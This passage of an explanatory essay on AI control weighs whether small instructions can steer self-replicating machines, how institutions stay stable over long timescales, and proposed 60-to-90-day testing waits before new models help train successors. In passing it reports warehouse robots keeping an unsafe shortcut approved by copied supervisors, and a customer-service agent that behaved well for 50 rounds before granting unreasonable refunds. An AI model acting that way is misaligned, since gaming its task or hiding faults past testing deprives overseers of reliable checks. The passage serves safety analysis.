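Landry, whom Ellen consulted about Shulman's argument, doubted that the instruction would work. Shulman's probe has to expand as fast as possible until some condition holds, such as there being nothing left to claim, and then do something different. Landry objected that the instruction might not survive a long period of optimisation, and that the probe might fail to recognise the condition. Above all, he thought the instruction was far too small for its task. He compared it to one person in an auditorium trying to direct 100,000 others who are all shouting at one another. An instruction detailed enough to direct the whole system would no longer be small, and the optimisation would have gradually removed it.

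Preserving the instruction in storage is the easiest of these problems, since error-correcting codes can keep a short instruction intact almost indefinitely. Selection against it is also extremely slow if losing it saves only a billionth of a probe's resources. And a small signal can control a very large system if engineers have built the system to respond to it. An emergency stop button carries one bit, yet it can halt a whole factory because the power to every motor runs through it. Similarly, the speaker in the auditorium would do much better with control of the lights and doors.

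Landry's objection is stronger when the instruction needs interpretation. "Stop when you receive a validly signed order" is short, and a simple program can carry it out. "Keep the planet fit for people" is just as short, but obeying it takes knowledge of toxicology, ecology and much else, which the machinery would have to keep updating. Shulman allowed for a simpler version, in which the probes only have to comply with later orders sent after them. This keeps the instruction simple, but whoever sends the orders has to stay trustworthy for as long as the probes must obey them.

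### What an aligned designer could do

Ellen got a different answer from a defender of *formal alignment*, the attempt to write down a goal in mathematics and build an AI that pursues it from the start. The defender argued that a sufficiently aligned and intelligent AI would understand Ellen's argument, see that the outcome was bad and prevent it. Conditions on Earth would then depend on the AI's decisions and not on selection. The defender assumed that people can build such an AI before AI does irreversible large-scale damage.

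The defender suggested that the AI could keep most of its machinery on uninhabited planets, run on biological hardware, whose needs are closer to ours, or copy whatever already keeps human civilisation going. Many copies of it could also inspect one another's software and switch off any that had become corrupted. If nothing else worked, it could spend much less than 500 years setting the world on a better course, then leave a warning about AI and shut itself down. If any one of these options would succeed, Ellen's claim that failure is certain is false.

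Ellen rejected each of them. Hardware that was really like living tissue would no longer be artificial and wouldn't have the same abilities, while the argument would still apply to hardware made of standard parts. Ellen agreed that deliberate design is fast, but said it is less thorough than natural selection. People developed the camera far more quickly than evolution produced the eye, but a camera doesn't heal or clean itself. Ellen said that moving to other planets assumed the conclusion, because the AI couldn't stay aligned long enough to be trusted with the plan.

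This last reply is weaker than it looks, because the AI only has to stay aligned until it has moved its factories or shut itself down. That might take decades, whereas Landry's own estimate for extinction is up to 500 years. Ellen would need to show that the AI would drift out of alignment before it acts. The defender still has to answer Petillo's point that the AI might recognise the danger too late. Keeping factories on other planets would also leave some machinery near people, because the defender wanted the AI to stop anyone on Earth from building a dangerous competitor.

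### Centuries, or the life of the universe

How much stability is enough depends on how long it has to last. Suppose an institution has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per century of an irreversible failure. Over 500 years the total risk is 0.05%, which many people would accept. Over a million years it is 63%, and over a billion years failure is practically certain. Someone who wants people to survive the next few centuries and someone who wants a guarantee until the stars burn out can therefore disagree about whether the same institution is stable enough.

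The failure rate could fall over time. Forethought notes that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades, use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and then repeat the process. If the risk fell fast enough with each extension, the total risk of failure would stay small forever, as it can for a machine that keeps tightening its tests. It is unknown whether any institution could keep this up.

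Forethought is most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because an institution could last that long without any innovation. Over longer periods, stagnation becomes dangerous because the ageing Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and an institution that had never learned to leave would not survive. Forethought puts the chance that a society could be made stable for a trillion years at no less than 20%, and thinks it more likely than not if no alien civilisation interferes, though it admits that it can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

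Stability can also preserve bad goals. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Suppose the warehouse had frozen its software in the month after the robots began cutting through the aisle. Every reset would have restored the shortcut, and supervisors copied from that version would have approved it. Resets also raise an ethical problem if AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, because people would not accept repeatedly resetting a human mind.

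Forethought suggests making an institution resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Some stability may be necessary, because without it somebody could eventually lock in something worse. An institution with no exceptions could never correct its founders' mistakes. But any exception can also let in new mistakes, and a machine that influenced how people voted could use the vote to change the rules.

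### Waiting before the next model

A milder form of this trade-off is under debate for AI systems that help build their successors. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published that November, outlines legislation that would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model significantly more capable than earlier ones could be used to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Other rules would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies.

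Anthropic has begun with an experimental 14-day wait. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it also postponed the start of main training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the company's models, had found that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

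annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how such a wait could work. The developer sends an auditor the hash of a model's parameters, which fixes exactly which version is under test. For a set number of days, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. It may go on training the model in the meantime, but each later version needs a hash and a wait of its own. The minimum could start at 10 days and rise to 90, partly because more capable models have problems that short tests are less likely to reveal, such as those that depend on memory or on many agents working together.

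The extra days of testing would raise the chance of finding a fault. If a fault appears at random, on average once in 30 days of testing, a 14-day test has a 37% chance of finding it, a 60-day test 86% and a 90-day test 95%. If it appears once a year on average, those chances fall to 4%, 15% and 22%. Testing many copies at once would help a lot with faults that can appear at any moment. It would help much less with faults that appear only after a long history, as with the customer-service agent that behaved well for 50 rounds before it began to grant unreasonable refunds.

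The wait would delay powerful AI less than its length might suggest. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that waiting 60 days after each new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, and waiting 14 days would delay it by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they don't independently confirm each other.

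These figures measure how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. More directly, the wait gives every new model a period of testing before it can influence the next one, even if the overall schedule hardly moves. Its weakness is that models become harder to test while the period stays the same length, unless the agency keeps extending it.

Competition limits how long any company will wait on its own. The Straits Times took the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of that pressure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. A law would impose the same wait on every American company, so none could get ahead of the others by skipping it, but foreign companies could still gain on them. Lifland thinks making the risk very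 small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate one.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He accepts that the risks can never be zero but believes the right choices can make them very small. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour, when the only safe choice is to stop.
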